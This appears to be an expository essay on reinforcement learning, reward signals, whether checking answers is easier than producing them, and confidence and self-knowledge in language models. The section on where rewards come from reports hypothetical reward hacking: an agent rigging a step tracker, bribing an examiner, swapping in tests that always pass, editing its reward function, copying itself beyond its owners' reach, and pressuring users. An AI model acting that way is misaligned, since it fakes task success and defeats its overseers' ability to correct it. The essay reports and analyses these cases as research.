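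Suppose the network gives a tempting capture a probability of 60% and a quiet move 10%. Searching further ahead shows that the capture usually turns out badly. After 800 runs, the search has tried the capture 100 times and the quiet move 600 times, which gives new probabilities of 12.5% and 75%. AlphaZero chooses its move from these new probabilities and also trains the network on them, so next time the network is more likely to propose the quiet move before any search.

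At the end of the game comes the result $z$, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Apart from a term that keeps the weights small, training reduces

$$(z-v)^2 - \sum_a \pi(a)\log p(a),$$

where $\pi(a)$ are the probabilities from the search. The first part pulls the value towards the actual result. The second pulls the first proposal towards the outcome of the search. The search depends on the values, so the result of the game indirectly corrects the proposals too. If a wrong value leads the search to bad moves, the program tends to lose, and the losses lower the value.

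Nobody labelled AlphaZero's positions or tuned its scoring function, so it comes much closer to the strong reading than Deep Blue does. It still does not meet that reading, because people wrote the rules, including the rule that checkmate wins, and designed the search that revises its initial choice of moves.

### Estimates that go wrong together

A value function that learns from its own estimates may not settle on stable values. Mathematicians have proved that temporal-difference learning reaches the right values if the learner stores a separate number for every situation, keeps to one way of behaving, gets enough experience, and makes its updates smaller at a suitable rate. But a neural network uses the same weights for many situations, so correcting one value changes others.

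Learned values can move far from the correct ones even in a very small example. Suppose a single weight $w$, starting at 1, determines the values of two situations, $w$ for the first and $2w$ for the second. The first always leads to the second, after which the episode ends. There is never any reward, so both values should be 0. With a discount of 1, the error in the first situation is $2w - w = w$, and an update with a step size of 0.1 changes $w$ to $1.1w$. This raises the first value, but it raises the second by twice as much, so the next error is larger. After 100 such updates, $w$ is above 13,000.

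The values grow without limit only because the learner keeps updating the first situation and never the second. If it follows each episode to the end, the second update corrects the estimate of $2w$ toward 0, which reduces $w$ by 40%. Each full episode then multiplies $w$ by 0.66, so $w$ soon approaches 0. Sutton's textbook with Andrew Barto uses the term "deadly triad" for the dangerous combination of learning from one's own estimates, sharing weights between situations, and training on situations in proportions that don't match the behaviour under evaluation.

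The objection is sound, but it applies to some learners more than others. TD-Gammon trained on complete games it had played, and AlphaZero trained its values directly on final results. Neither design guarantees in general that a large network will learn the right values.

Estimates can also stabilize at wrong values. Tesauro warns that a program playing only against itself may visit a narrow range of positions and develop "some horrible strategy" that gives consistent results within that range. Researchers had found such failures in checkers and Go. Backgammon's dice helped by forcing the program into more varied positions. They also helped ensure that even random games ended with a result. Tesauro expected that games without dice would need another source of randomness. AlphaZero's designers supplied this by adding noise to the network's proposals during training.

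Even accurate predictions may be of little use. *When is a Prediction Knowledge?* (Kearney and Pilarski, 2019) compares two predictors of the elbow angle of a robotic arm that a person was operating. Both were supposed to anticipate the angle over roughly the next two and a half seconds. One had the smaller error throughout, but it only followed the current angle. The other rose and fell before the angle did, which is what a controller needs. A machine that checked its predictors by their error would have kept the wrong one. Kearney and Pilarski also note that in working systems for bionic limbs and laser welding, engineers decided what the system should predict. In 2019, it was still largely unknown how a machine could make that choice for itself.

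### Where the reward comes from

Games of backgammon and chess end in a clear result, but most real-world tasks do not. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton propose extending the method to open-ended tasks. The essay distinguishes rewards based on a person's judgement of an action in advance from grounded rewards, which measure the action's effects. An expert's mark for a cake recipe they have only read is an advance judgement, while a report of how the cake tasted from someone who ate it is a grounded reward, even though a human provides it.

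The distinction matters because an agent trained on advance judgements cannot discover a strategy that its judges fail to appreciate. Experts of the time would have marked down TD-Gammon's opening move, for example. Silver and Sutton expect grounded signals to be plentiful: an agent that teaches Spanish could learn from exam results, and one that designs materials could learn from measured strength. Silver and Sutton cite AlphaProof, DeepMind's system for proving theorems, as an example of a transition already under way. It started with about a hundred thousand human-written formal proofs, then generated a hundred million more by interacting with a formal proof system. Its reward is grounded, although people designed the proof system.

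Somebody still has to choose which signal to reward. Sutton tells Patel that the reward function is "arbitrary": for a chess player it is winning, and for a squirrel it may be getting nuts. The world determines whether the squirrel gets the nut, but evolution made nuts matter to the squirrel. For machines, Silver and Sutton suggest that a user could state a broad goal, such as getting fitter. A neural network would turn that goal into a reward by combining measurements such as heart rate, sleep and steps, and adjust the combination if the user was dissatisfied.

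Steven Byrnes, who studies how to make reinforcement learning agents safe, objects in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) that such a reward may measure the wrong thing. If the reward counts steps on a wearable tracker, he points out, an agent could take the tracker from its owner and attach it to a paint shaker. If the reward is based on exam results, the agent could bribe the examiner. An agent that is supposed to write working code could replace the tests with ones that always pass. In each case, the agent could correctly confirm from experience that its reward went up. It would still have failed at the task, and more experience with the same reward would not reveal the failure.

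Byrnes adds a second problem, which is that an agent's value function, its learned estimate of the reward, may differ from the actual reward in unfamiliar circumstances. The agent has to rely on this estimate because it judges a plan before carrying it out. His example is a person who refuses an addictive drug because they foresee the addiction, although the brain's reward system would rate the drug highly. Experience normally corrects a wrong estimate afterwards, but that is too late if the plan was to edit the reward function itself or to copy the agent somewhere its owners cannot reach.

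Silver and Sutton argue that if a reward is bad, signs of human concern could lead the system to change it before much harm is done, though they concede that nothing guarantees perfect alignment with what people want. Byrnes replies that the user's feedback is one more signal, which an agent could obtain by pressuring or manipulating the user. He thinks choosing flexibly among a hundred signals does not help if maximising any of them is dangerous.

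Byrnes accepts that developers can now fix most such problems by observing bad behaviour and changing the reward. In one well-known case, an agent in a boat-racing game collected points by going round in circles while on fire, and its designers could fix this by altering the game or the scoring. He expects this approach to stop working once agents can foresee the correction and plan around it. That forecast is much more speculative than the first point, which holds even for agents that are not very capable. An agent can learn from experience how well it is doing by a given standard, but it needs another source of information to find out that the standard is wrong.

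### Generating and evaluating

Sutton thinks large language models lack even a standard to check their answers against. In the interview with Patel, he argues that a model trained to imitate text has "no ground truth", because nothing in its normal operation reveals whether it said the right thing. When Patel objects that models notice mistakes mid-calculation and start again, Sutton answers that the models don't change as a result of what happens. He makes an exception for mathematics, where a system can have the goal of finding a proof.

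Patel (2025), in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, replies that this description no longer fits the models people use. Models trained further by reinforcement learning with a checker had already reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Patel also defends the imitation training that comes first, because a model that began with random output would almost never solve an olympiad problem and so would get almost no reward to learn from. He agrees with Sutton that people build the problems and checkers for this training, and that the models do not keep learning while in use.

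Sutton restated his position in "AI Creativity and Discovery", a talk recorded for a 2026 workshop on science and AI. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* reports that he divides discovery into producing different possibilities (variation), testing them (evaluation) and keeping the ones that work (selective retention). A purely generative model does only the first. Without evaluation, Sutton says, a novelty "flickers away and is lost". If someone asks an image generator for a hundred pictures and picks the best, that person has done the evaluating.

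Sutton applies his verdict only to models that do not evaluate their output at run time. He names several systems that he considers "capable of true creativity and true discovery", including AlphaGo, its successor AlphaZero, AlphaProof and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which is a language model that can run the code it writes and see whether it works. The Context's *Sutton Says Supervised Generative AI Can't Discover. Half of That Holds* (2026) argues that these examples undo the part of his verdict that concerns language models. That seems right. If a language model becomes capable of discovery once it can run a program and read the result, then his argument is against using such models without feedback, which developers had largely stopped doing for mathematics and programming by the time he spoke.

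AlphaFold, which predicts the structures of proteins, is also on Sutton's list but fits it less well. It learned mainly through supervised learning, from structures that scientists had already determined. It does not test its predictions against real proteins, but it does estimate how accurate each part of a predicted structure is. If that estimate counts as evaluation, then a language model that rereads its own proof and rejects it might also qualify, provided that most of the proofs it rejects are wrong.

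## Whether checking is easier than solving

Many researchers expect language models to recognise good proofs even when they can't reliably write them. They argue that checking a solution is easier than finding one. If that is true of a problem, it should also be true for a machine working on it. The machine can then improve its answers by writing several solutions and discarding those that fail its own check.

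*Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) gives a typical argument that checking is easier than solving. To solve a problem, a model has to find a whole chain of deductions that fit together, but to verify a solution it only has to check whether a given chain is valid. A model that struggles to find the answer may therefore still recognise it. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the AI safety researcher Jan Leike treats this as a general principle, that evaluation is easier than generation. His example is a bug in a large program, which is much easier to confirm once someone has pointed it out than to find. Each step of the argument holds only in some cases.

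### Tasks that are harder to check than to do

Jason Wei, an AI researcher, gives examples in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* of tasks where checking is easier than solving and tasks where it isn't. A Sudoku takes a long time to solve and a moment to check. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing the essay. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a few seconds, but it would take years to find out whether it is good for people.

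Wei also counts a website like Instagram as easy to check, since any visitor can quickly see whether it works. This is true of visible functions such as uploading a photo, but a visitor can't confirm that the accounts are safe from intruders. Leike's example has the same limit. A bug report shows the checker where to look, but there is usually no comparable evidence that a program has no bugs. Similarly, the definition of NP requires short evidence only when a solution exists.

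Checking can also be hard because the verifier lacks something the solver had. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but someone who sees only the product and has to confirm that it has exactly two prime factors would generally have to find them, which is much harder. If the solver supplies the two primes, checking is easy again. A machine that checks its own work has an advantage here if it keeps a record of how it reached the solution.

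Wei points out that people can make a task easier to check by doing some work beforehand. With an answer key, anyone can mark a competition problem at once, and with a good set of tests, a programmer can check code without reading it. But somebody had to solve the problem to write the key, so some tasks that seem easy to check are easy only because a person has already done the hard part.

Wei's "verifier's law" is that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train an AI system to solve it. He expects AI to solve every solvable task if people agree on what a good solution is and can check solutions quickly, many at a time, with a check that closely tracks their quality and can rank them. One such task is finding the smallest hexagon that will hold eleven hexagons of a fixed size. The bison diet does not qualify because testing it takes too long.

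### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, defined a measure of how much a solver gains from a verifier. Let $J(f)$ be the average score of the answers from a solver $f$. For questions with right and wrong answers, this is its accuracy. A verifier $g$ scores each answer, and the researchers turn the score into a weight. They multiply the answer's probability by the weight and rescale, so that the probabilities again add up to 1. If $f_g$ is the reweighted solver, the generation-verification gap is

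$$\text{gap}(f,g) = J(f_g) - J(f).$$

In self-verification, $f$ and $g$ are the same model. The simplest weights are 1 for an accepted answer and 0 for a rejected one, which is equivalent to discarding the rejected answers.

Suppose a model answers a question 100 times and is right 50 times. As a verifier, it accepts 90% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones, or 45 right answers and 15 wrong ones. Of these 60 answers, 75% are right, so the gap between this and the original 50% is 25 percentage points. If the model accepted 90% of the wrong answers too, it would accept 45 right answers and 45 wrong ones, and the gap would be zero. It would recognise right answers as often as before, but an answer it accepted would be no more likely to be right than one it rejected.

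More generally, let $a$ be the solver's accuracy, $t$ the share of right answers that the verifier accepts, and $q$ the share of wrong answers that it accepts, which is its false positive rate. Then

$$\text{gap} = \frac{at}{at+(1-a)q} - a = \frac{a(1-a)(t-q)}{at+(1-a)q}.$$

For any solver that is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, the gap is positive exactly when the verifier accepts right answers more often than wrong ones ($t > q$). A positive gap therefore doesn't require checking to be easier than solving. A solver that is right 95% of the time gains about half a percentage point from a verifier that accepts 90% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones. But a positive gap does not make the accepted answers trustworthy. If a solver is right only 5% of the time, and the verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, then 86% of the accepted answers are wrong.

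Lu and colleagues call essentially the same difference "verifier gain". They tested it on 144 pairings of solver and verifier, in which the solver made up to ten attempts, stopping when the verifier accepted an answer. The formula predicted the actual improvement well. They warn against judging a verifier by its accuracy alone. If a solver is right 90% of the time, a verifier that accepts every answer is 90% accurate but doesn't improve the results.

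### Easy checks that models fail

Song and colleagues measured the gap in base models, which have been trained only to predict text, from several open families, including Qwen, Llama and Yi. For each problem, they sampled 128 answers from a model and had the same model judge each answer once.

On school arithmetic, most models gained a few points of accuracy from checking their own answers. The largest Qwen-1.5 model, which was right 74.6% of the time, gained between 2.0 and 6.4 points, depending on how the researchers obtained its verdicts. A 14-billion-parameter model from the same family gained about 2 points when it had to explain each verdict. When the researchers instead kept the answers for which it gave the word "Correct" the highest probability, it lost as much as 5.6 points.

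Song and colleagues write that the gap is zero or negative for small models under nearly all methods. Their detailed results show this clearly only for the smallest Qwen-1.5 model, which has half a billion parameters. The other two small models they name mostly had positive gaps, though often tiny ones.

Song and colleagues tested self-verification on 288 four-by-four Sudoku puzzles, and hardly any models improved apart from a few of the largest. The largest Qwen-2 model went from 8.8% to 25.8%. Sudoku should have been the best case for self-verification, because a verifier only had to look for repeated or altered digits. The researchers suggest that the training text contained plenty of examples of people checking mathematics but few of people checking Sudoku. Their explanation came after the fact, but it is plausible. A language model will not necessarily follow an efficient checking procedure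 just because one exists, and the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati doubts that a problem's complexity makes any difference to how language models perform.

Lu and colleagues found that models gained less from verification on matrix multiplication than on Sudoku. They attribute this to the lack of a shortcut for checking a matrix product. Freivalds' test does provide a shortcut, using random vectors, but it helps only if the verifier uses it.

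The evidence on mathematical proofs is more encouraging. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) compares verifiers by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of valid proofs they accept and the share of invalid proofs they reject. Smaller models came within about 10% of the strongest ones, although the strongest are much better at solving problems. The smaller models were less consistent, but one of them, Qwen3.5-35B, matched Gemini 3.1 Pro when several differently worded prompts were combined. A model may therefore be able to check a proof but do it badly with an ordinary prompt.

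### Recognising a fact and recalling it

Song and colleagues also tried trivia questions, and there the gap was close to zero for nearly every model. They reasoned that a model either has learned a fact or hasn't, so checking its answer adds little. People, though, often fail to recall a name that they can pick out of a list. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) investigated whether language models can also recognize answers that they fail to recall.

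They distinguish this factual gap from a computational gap, where a solution takes more work to find than to check, and from an aesthetic gap, where people can recognise great prose that they could never write. They chose to study facts because factual questions have definite answers and because researchers can trace a model's knowledge of a fact to particular training sentences.

Outsiders rarely know how often a real fact appears in a model's training text, so the researchers used 150 invented ones, such as that Hoibalbali cures a disease named Blue Striped Axzazari. They trained eight models on ten differently worded sentences for each fact, using two sizes from each of the Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2 families. As training went on, they tested whether a model could name the cure, confirm it when proposed, and reject a false pairing. The training sentences never included such questions.

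All eight models learned to verify the facts before they could produce them. For a while, a model could recognise a cure well above chance but could hardly ever name it. The gap usually closed with more training, although the smaller Phi-4 model still had one at the end. The training loss, the error measure that developers normally watch, did not show when the gap opened or closed.

The team then trained the models on about a thousand unrelated sentences based on Wikipedia. The models soon lost most of their ability to produce the invented facts. Their ability to verify them declined more slowly and levelled off higher, especially in the larger models.

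In another test, the researchers changed the answer in every training sentence. The models then gave the new answer instead of the old one, but when asked to verify answers, they accepted both. Davidson and colleagues call this a "multi-verse" state. None of the new sentences explicitly denied the old fact, and real-world news seldom does either.

The team tested the GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 families on events from 2002 to 2024 to see whether the same pattern appears in leading commercial models. They asked about stock market closing values, which get the most coverage, basketball scores, which get less, and winning lottery numbers, which get the least. The models could neither produce nor verify the facts with the least coverage. They could verify but not produce facts with more coverage, and could do both for facts with the most. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 produced the right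 score half the time, accepted the right score 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time.

The researchers also asked models which song held a given place in the US charts in a given week. The models rejected a random wrong song from the top ten more often than a wrong song that had held that place a week earlier or later. This looks like a milder form of the multi-verse state.

Comparing scores for producing and verifying answers can be misleading, because guessing gets half of yes-or-no questions right and almost no open ones. The smallest GPT 5.4 model produced essentially no correct answers and scored 39% on verification, below the 50% expected from guessing, yet the paper's uncorrected figures count this as a 39-point gap. The researchers also report a measure that subtracts the score expected from guessing, and by that measure smaller models were worse verifiers.

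High verification scores don't always come from knowledge. In one response about a lottery draw, a model accepted the numbers on the grounds that statements in such prompts are often accurate. When allowed to reason for longer, the largest GPT 5.4 model accepted more of the true statements (90% instead of 82%) but rejected slightly fewer of the false ones (61% instead of 64%), and it was no better at producing answers.

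Davidson and colleagues think that Song and colleagues found no gap on trivia because their models had seen the facts often enough to answer questions as well as they could check answers. That can't be the whole explanation, since the largest Qwen-2 model answered only 41% of the questions correctly. The source of the wrong answers may matter as much. In the tests of commercial models, the researchers made wrong answers by altering right ones, for example changing a basketball score by up to ten points. Song and colleagues had each model judge its own mistakes. Someone who misremembers a score will probably accept the misremembered version, even if they would reject a different wrong score.

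### How errors in judging limit accuracy

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proved a relation between the two abilities for base models. They divide all the plausible statements of some kind into a set $V$ of valid ones and a set $E$ of errors. The model produces an error with probability $\text{err}$. To use the same model as a judge, they accept a statement if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of possible errors. The judge faces an equal mixture of valid statements, drawn as they occur in the training text, and errors picked at random. If it misclassifies a share $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ of them (the letters stand for "Is it valid?"), then

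$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta.$$

The second term on the right is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right, as with a birthday, which has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, $\delta$, measures a kind of miscalibration, the difference between how often the model produces statements the judge accepts and how often such statements occur in the training text. Kalai and colleagues argue that ordinary pretraining keeps this difference small. So if the judge misclassifies 20% of birthday claims, the model must get nearly 40% of the birthdays it produces wrong.

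Suppose the judge accepts a share $k$ of all possible errors. Each of these has a probability above $1/|E|$, so together they make up at least a share $k$ of the model's output. Suppose the judge also rejects valid statements that make up a share $m$ of the training text. A calibrated model then spends about a share $m$ of its output on statements that the judge rejects. Nearly all of that output must be errors, because each valid statement in it has a probability of at most $1/|E|$. The model's error rate is therefore at least about $k+m$. The two halves of the test count equally, so the judge's error rate is $(k+m)/2$.

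This partly supports the optimists, because it means a base model that rarely produces errors can also serve as a good judge. But the judge may not be able to improve the model's answers. If a model has never seen anyone's birthday, it will nearly always produce a wrong date, and its judge will do no better than chance. The inequality still holds in this case, but using the judge to filter the model's answers would not make them more accurate.

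The test also uses random errors, but a model that checks its own work must catch the errors it tends to make. It often gives these errors a high probability, and this judge accepts every statement whose probability is high enough. A model that reasons about its answer before judging it might do better, but the inequality doesn't guarantee that.

### How much a model gains from its own checks

In the experiments by Song and colleagues, the relative gap grew with the amount of computing used in pretraining, but the gap itself, which is the gain from a model checking its own answers, did not grow steadily. The relative gap divides the gain on each question by the room left for improvement. A solver that improves from 50% to 75% has gained half of the available 50 points, so its relative gap is 50%.

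When models rated answers from 1 to 10, for instance, the Qwen-1.5 models with 4 billion and 72 billion parameters both gained a little over 2 points on school arithmetic. The larger model was already right 75% of the time and the smaller one 50%, so the relative gap was about 15% for the larger and 7% for the smaller. Song and colleagues conjecture that the relative gap rises in proportion to the logarithm of the computing used, provided the models are asked for verdicts in a suitable way.

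Some of this rise would occur even if larger models were no better at judging. With a verifier that accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, the relative gap is 50% if the solver is right half the time and 66% if it is right 95% of the time. The researchers got better evidence by keeping the solver the same and using larger and larger models as verifiers, which increased the gap. When they kept the verifier the same and used stronger solvers, the gap shrank, which they attribute to the stronger solvers' mistakes being harder to detect.

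The gains also run out. Song and colleagues trained Qwen-1.5 models on answers the models had accepted, then repeated the process with the retrained models. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, regardless of model size. Part of the first round's improvement came from learning to write answers in the format the test required.

The models' answers also became less varied. A retrained model was more likely to be right on one attempt, but less likely to find the right answer at least once in many attempts. It apparently kept giving some wrong answers that its own check accepted. This loss did not occur when the researchers filtered the answers with an answer key instead.

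Newer models gain even less from a separate check. Lu and colleagues found that Qwen3 and DeepSeek models, which had extra training in reasoning, gained very little from checking their own answers, while the older Llama3 and Qwen2.5 models gained more. They suggest that the newer models already check their work while solving. If so, a small gap means the model has already used much of its ability to check. But Lu and colleagues also compared Qwen models before and after the extra training, and found that it made them more likely to accept their own wrong answers. The two findings may be connected, because any mistake left after a model checks its work is one it has already missed once.

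## Whether a machine can tell when it is right

A model that has missed a mistake may still be less sure of that answer than of its others. It could then warn the user, keep working or pass the problem to someone else, even without finding the error. This would require some knowledge of its own thinking. Psychologists were studying this kind of knowledge long before language models existed.

### Monitoring and control

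In 1965 the psychologist Joseph Hart studied the "feeling of knowing", a person's sense that they would recognise an answer they can't recall, and found it fairly accurate. Thomas Nelson and Louis Narens later proposed a framework for metacognition with two levels. The object level does the remembering and problem-solving. The meta level monitors the object level by receiving information about it, and controls it by sending instructions back. A student monitors her learning when she judges which chapters she knows, and controls it when she spends the evening on the others.

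Michael Cox traced the idea through AI in a 2005 review, "Metacognition in Computation". One strand goes back to Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, who around 1990 worked out how a program should decide how long to think. They treated further thinking as an action with a cost:

$$\text{value of thinking} = E[\text{worth of best option afterwards}] - \text{worth of best option now} - \text{cost of time}.$$

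Suppose a program must choose between option A, worth 10, and option B, which is equally likely to be worth 14 or 2. B is worth 8 on average, so without further computation the program takes A. If more computation would reveal B's worth, the program would take B half the time and A the other half, for an average of 12. The computation is worthwhile if the time it takes reduces the payoff by less than 2. If B could only be worth 9 or 7, the computation would be pointless, because A would be the better choice either way.

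The calculation depends on good monitoring, because a program that underestimates how wrong it may be about B will stop thinking too early. *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) surveys the research on metacognition in language models. Much of the experimental work in this field tests how far a model's confidence can be trusted.

### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, gets 60 right, and gives every answer a confidence of 60%. It is perfectly calibrated because its confidence matches its accuracy, but a user can't use those scores to tell which 40 answers are wrong. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that this kind of constant confidence gets a perfect score on the usual measure, expected calibration error. This measure groups answers by confidence and averages the differences between each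 group's confidence and its accuracy.

A second model also gets 60 right, but it gives its right answers 99% confidence and its wrong answers 98%. It is badly calibrated, but anyone who knew this pattern could separate right from wrong perfectly with a cutoff of 98.5%. The ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones is called discrimination.

Any cutoff turns confidence into a verifier that accepts answers above the cutoff and rejects the rest. The verifier accepts a share $t$ of the right answers and a share $q$ of the wrong ones, the same two quantities that determined whether checking improved a solver's accuracy. The ROC curve plots $t$ against $q$ for every possible cutoff, and the area under it (AUROC) measures discrimination. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) defines AUROC more intuitively as the probability that a randomly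 chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A tie counts as half.

Suppose three right answers have confidences of 90%, 80% and 60%, and two wrong answers have 70% and 50%. There are six ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one, and the right answer has the higher confidence in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. The model that always gives 60% scores 0.5, no better than guessing, and the model that gives 99% and 98% scores 1.

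Making a model's confidence match its accuracy doesn't necessarily make it better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports on 554 placements that GPT-4.1 made in a collaborative task. Only 53% were right, but the model's confidence, calculated from the probabilities it gave its choices, averaged 97%. Rescaling the probabilities brought average confidence down to 53%, but the AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right placements from wrong ones, went from 0.64 to 0.62. Engineers normally fit this kind of correction to answers that someone has already marked right or wrong.

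### What models report about their confidence

Modern research on confidence in language models goes back at least to 2022, when Saurav Kadavath and colleagues compared the probabilities that models gave to multiple-choice answers with how often those answers were right. Researchers can also ask a model how confident it is. The model needs no labels to reply, but researchers need them to check whether its stated confidence is informative.

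A model's stated confidence is often a poor guide to whether its answer is right. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) tested four models and found that their stated confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.53 to 0.60, where 0.5 is chance. A separate confidence measure, which the researchers calibrated themselves, reached 0.63 to 0.75. Yet stated confidence helped to predict when a model would decline to answer, even after the researchers controlled for the calibrated measure. The models' reports therefore seem to reflect something that also affects whether they answer, even if it is only weakly related to being right.

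Results differ between models and subjects. *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* (2026) reports that a Gemini model's stated confidence reached 0.75 on a set of medical questions. Stated confidence tended to separate right answers from wrong ones better where the model was more accurate, but the comparison covered only six combinations of model and test, too few to establish a trend.

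Checking a model's reasoning for consistency can make its confidence more realistic without helping to find its errors. *Multi-Agent Reasoning with Consistency Verification Improves Uncertainty Calibration in Medical MCQA* (2026) describes such a method for medical questions. The method reduced overconfidence by moving the confidence scores closer to the model's actual accuracy, but the scores separated right answers from wrong ones only as well as before, or slightly worse. It still gave high scores to wrong answers with consistent reasoning and lowered the scores of right answers with inconsistent reasoning.

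### Reading a model's internal states

A model's internal workings may contain better information about whether it is right than its reports do. As a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers for every token. These numbers are known as hidden states or activations, and researchers can train a probe, a small separate program, to predict something from them.

*Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied models that write long chains of thought and often reach several intermediate answers before settling on one. The researchers split each chain at phrases such as "wait" and "double-check". Another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, labelled each intermediate answer right or wrong by comparing it with the true answer. They then trained a probe to predict these labels from the reasoning model's hidden states at the end of each piece.

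For an 8-billion-parameter model, the probe had an AUROC of 0.82 on school arithmetic, 0.84 on competition mathematics and 0.67 on logic puzzles. A larger model's probe scored over 0.9 on problems from the AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, though that test had only 25 problems. Most of the probes were also well calibrated. The probe could predict to some extent whether an answer would be right before the model wrote it. A tenth of the way through the model's reasoning, the probe's accuracy was already within about 14 percentage points of its peak of 79%.

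The researchers then used the probe for the kind of control Russell and Wefald had proposed, stopping the model when an intermediate answer seemed good enough. At a 90% confidence cutoff, the model wrote 19% less text and was still right on 88.6% of problems. At an 85% cutoff, it wrote 24% less and accuracy fell to 88.2%. The model had often kept rechecking answers that the probe already rated as very likely right.

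The experiment does not fully support Zhang and colleagues' description of the signal as a "hidden verifier" that lets models assess their reasoning autonomously, because the researchers supplied much of the verifier themselves. The model produced the numbers, but the researchers used true answers to train the probe to recognize which patterns in those numbers went with being right, and to identify which cutoffs preserved accuracy. A probe trained on arithmetic was also little better than chance on logic puzzles, with an AUROC of 0.56, so it had not found a signal of correctness that worked for every subject.

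In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues looked for a signal of truth in models' hidden states without anyone marking statements true or false. They searched for a pattern that took opposite values for a statement and its negation, as truth does. But many other properties also reverse when a statement is negated, so someone still has to establish that the pattern represents truth. Someone also has to establish which value means "true", because the method doesn't determine that.

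### Inside knowledge or an outsider's guess

A model's confidence may be accurate without being based on any special information about the model itself. The model might assign lower confidence when a question is long and full of rare names, as any observer would. Similarly, some psychologists think that people judge whether they know an answer partly by how familiar the words in the question are, before searching their memory for it.

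Philosophers call special knowledge of one's own states "privileged access." *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which you feel directly but others must infer from your expression, words or physical measurements. If a machine has privileged access to its own correctness, it should predict its mistakes better than an equally well-informed outsider.

The same kind of comparison works for other facts about a model, such as its temperature, a setting that makes its choice of words more or less random. Researchers had found that a model could correctly report its own temperature after writing a sentence, which looked like introspection. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) gave the same prompt and sentence to other models, and they judged the temperature just as well. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models'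 inner workings, counts this result as evidence against privileged access.

An earlier experiment had suggested the opposite. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models to predict properties of their responses to hypothetical prompts, such as whether the response would be an even number or what its second character would be. They trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on examples of its own behaviour, and GPT-4o on the same number of examples of Llama's behaviour. Llama then predicted its own responses 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o did, although GPT-4o was the more capable model. The advantage disappeared on harder tasks, such as predicting features of a story.

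Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may predict its response by partly working it out internally. This would be a kind of self-knowledge, but the model could have it without knowing whether the response is right. For example, if a model would answer "40" to a sum whose correct answer is 39, it predicts its own behaviour correctly when it says its answer would be even.

Later results are mixed. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two small models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their answers. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. But in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a model's explanation of its answer helped others predict its behaviour more than an explanation from a different model that had given the same answer. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) found that models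 trained to explain their own internal workings did so better than other models could, even when the other models were more capable. These positive results concern how a model behaves or computes, and a model could explain its reasoning well without noticing that the reasoning is wrong.

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) gave the same questions to three models of similar size, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. For each model, they trained probes on labeled examples to predict whether it would answer correctly. One probe used the model's own hidden states, and the others used the hidden states of other models reading the same question.

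On the full tests, probes on a model's own states had little or no advantage over probes on another model's states. But the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones, so a probe on another model's states could do well by detecting when that model would struggle. The researchers therefore compared the probes on only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, a model's own states gave a consistent but small advantage. In a version of the test with a larger model added, most of the gains in AUROC were between 0.015 and 0.035. A model's own states gave no advantage on mathematics, and on one set of arithmetic problems the other models' states usually predicted correctness better.

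This pattern makes sense if models differ in what they remember but tend to find the same mathematics difficult. It also means a model may have little private information about its chances of success in mathematics. But the probes examined only how each model read the question, so the result doesn't rule out useful private signals that arise while a model works on its answer.

### Acting on uncertainty

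Another problem with asking models about themselves is that they can imitate the many descriptions of people's thoughts in their training text without examining anything. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, avoided self-reports by borrowing a method from research on animals, which can't describe their uncertainty but can decline a difficult trial.

Ackerman first tested models to find which questions each got wrong. In his Delegate Game, a model then either answers a question or passes it to a teammate whose record it has seen, aiming for as many right answers as possible between them. If a model can detect its own uncertainty, it should give the teammate the questions it got wrong in the first test. Ackerman measured how closely the model's decisions matched those results after allowing for visible clues such as the question's topic and length. No model scored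 above about 0.3, out of a maximum of 1, on any of the four sets of questions.

This could partly be because the models' internal confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right. When Ackerman compared the decisions with how uncertain a model had been in the earlier test, instead of whether it had been right, the best result rose to nearly 0.5. The models therefore seem to have used an internal signal to some extent, and newer models used it more.

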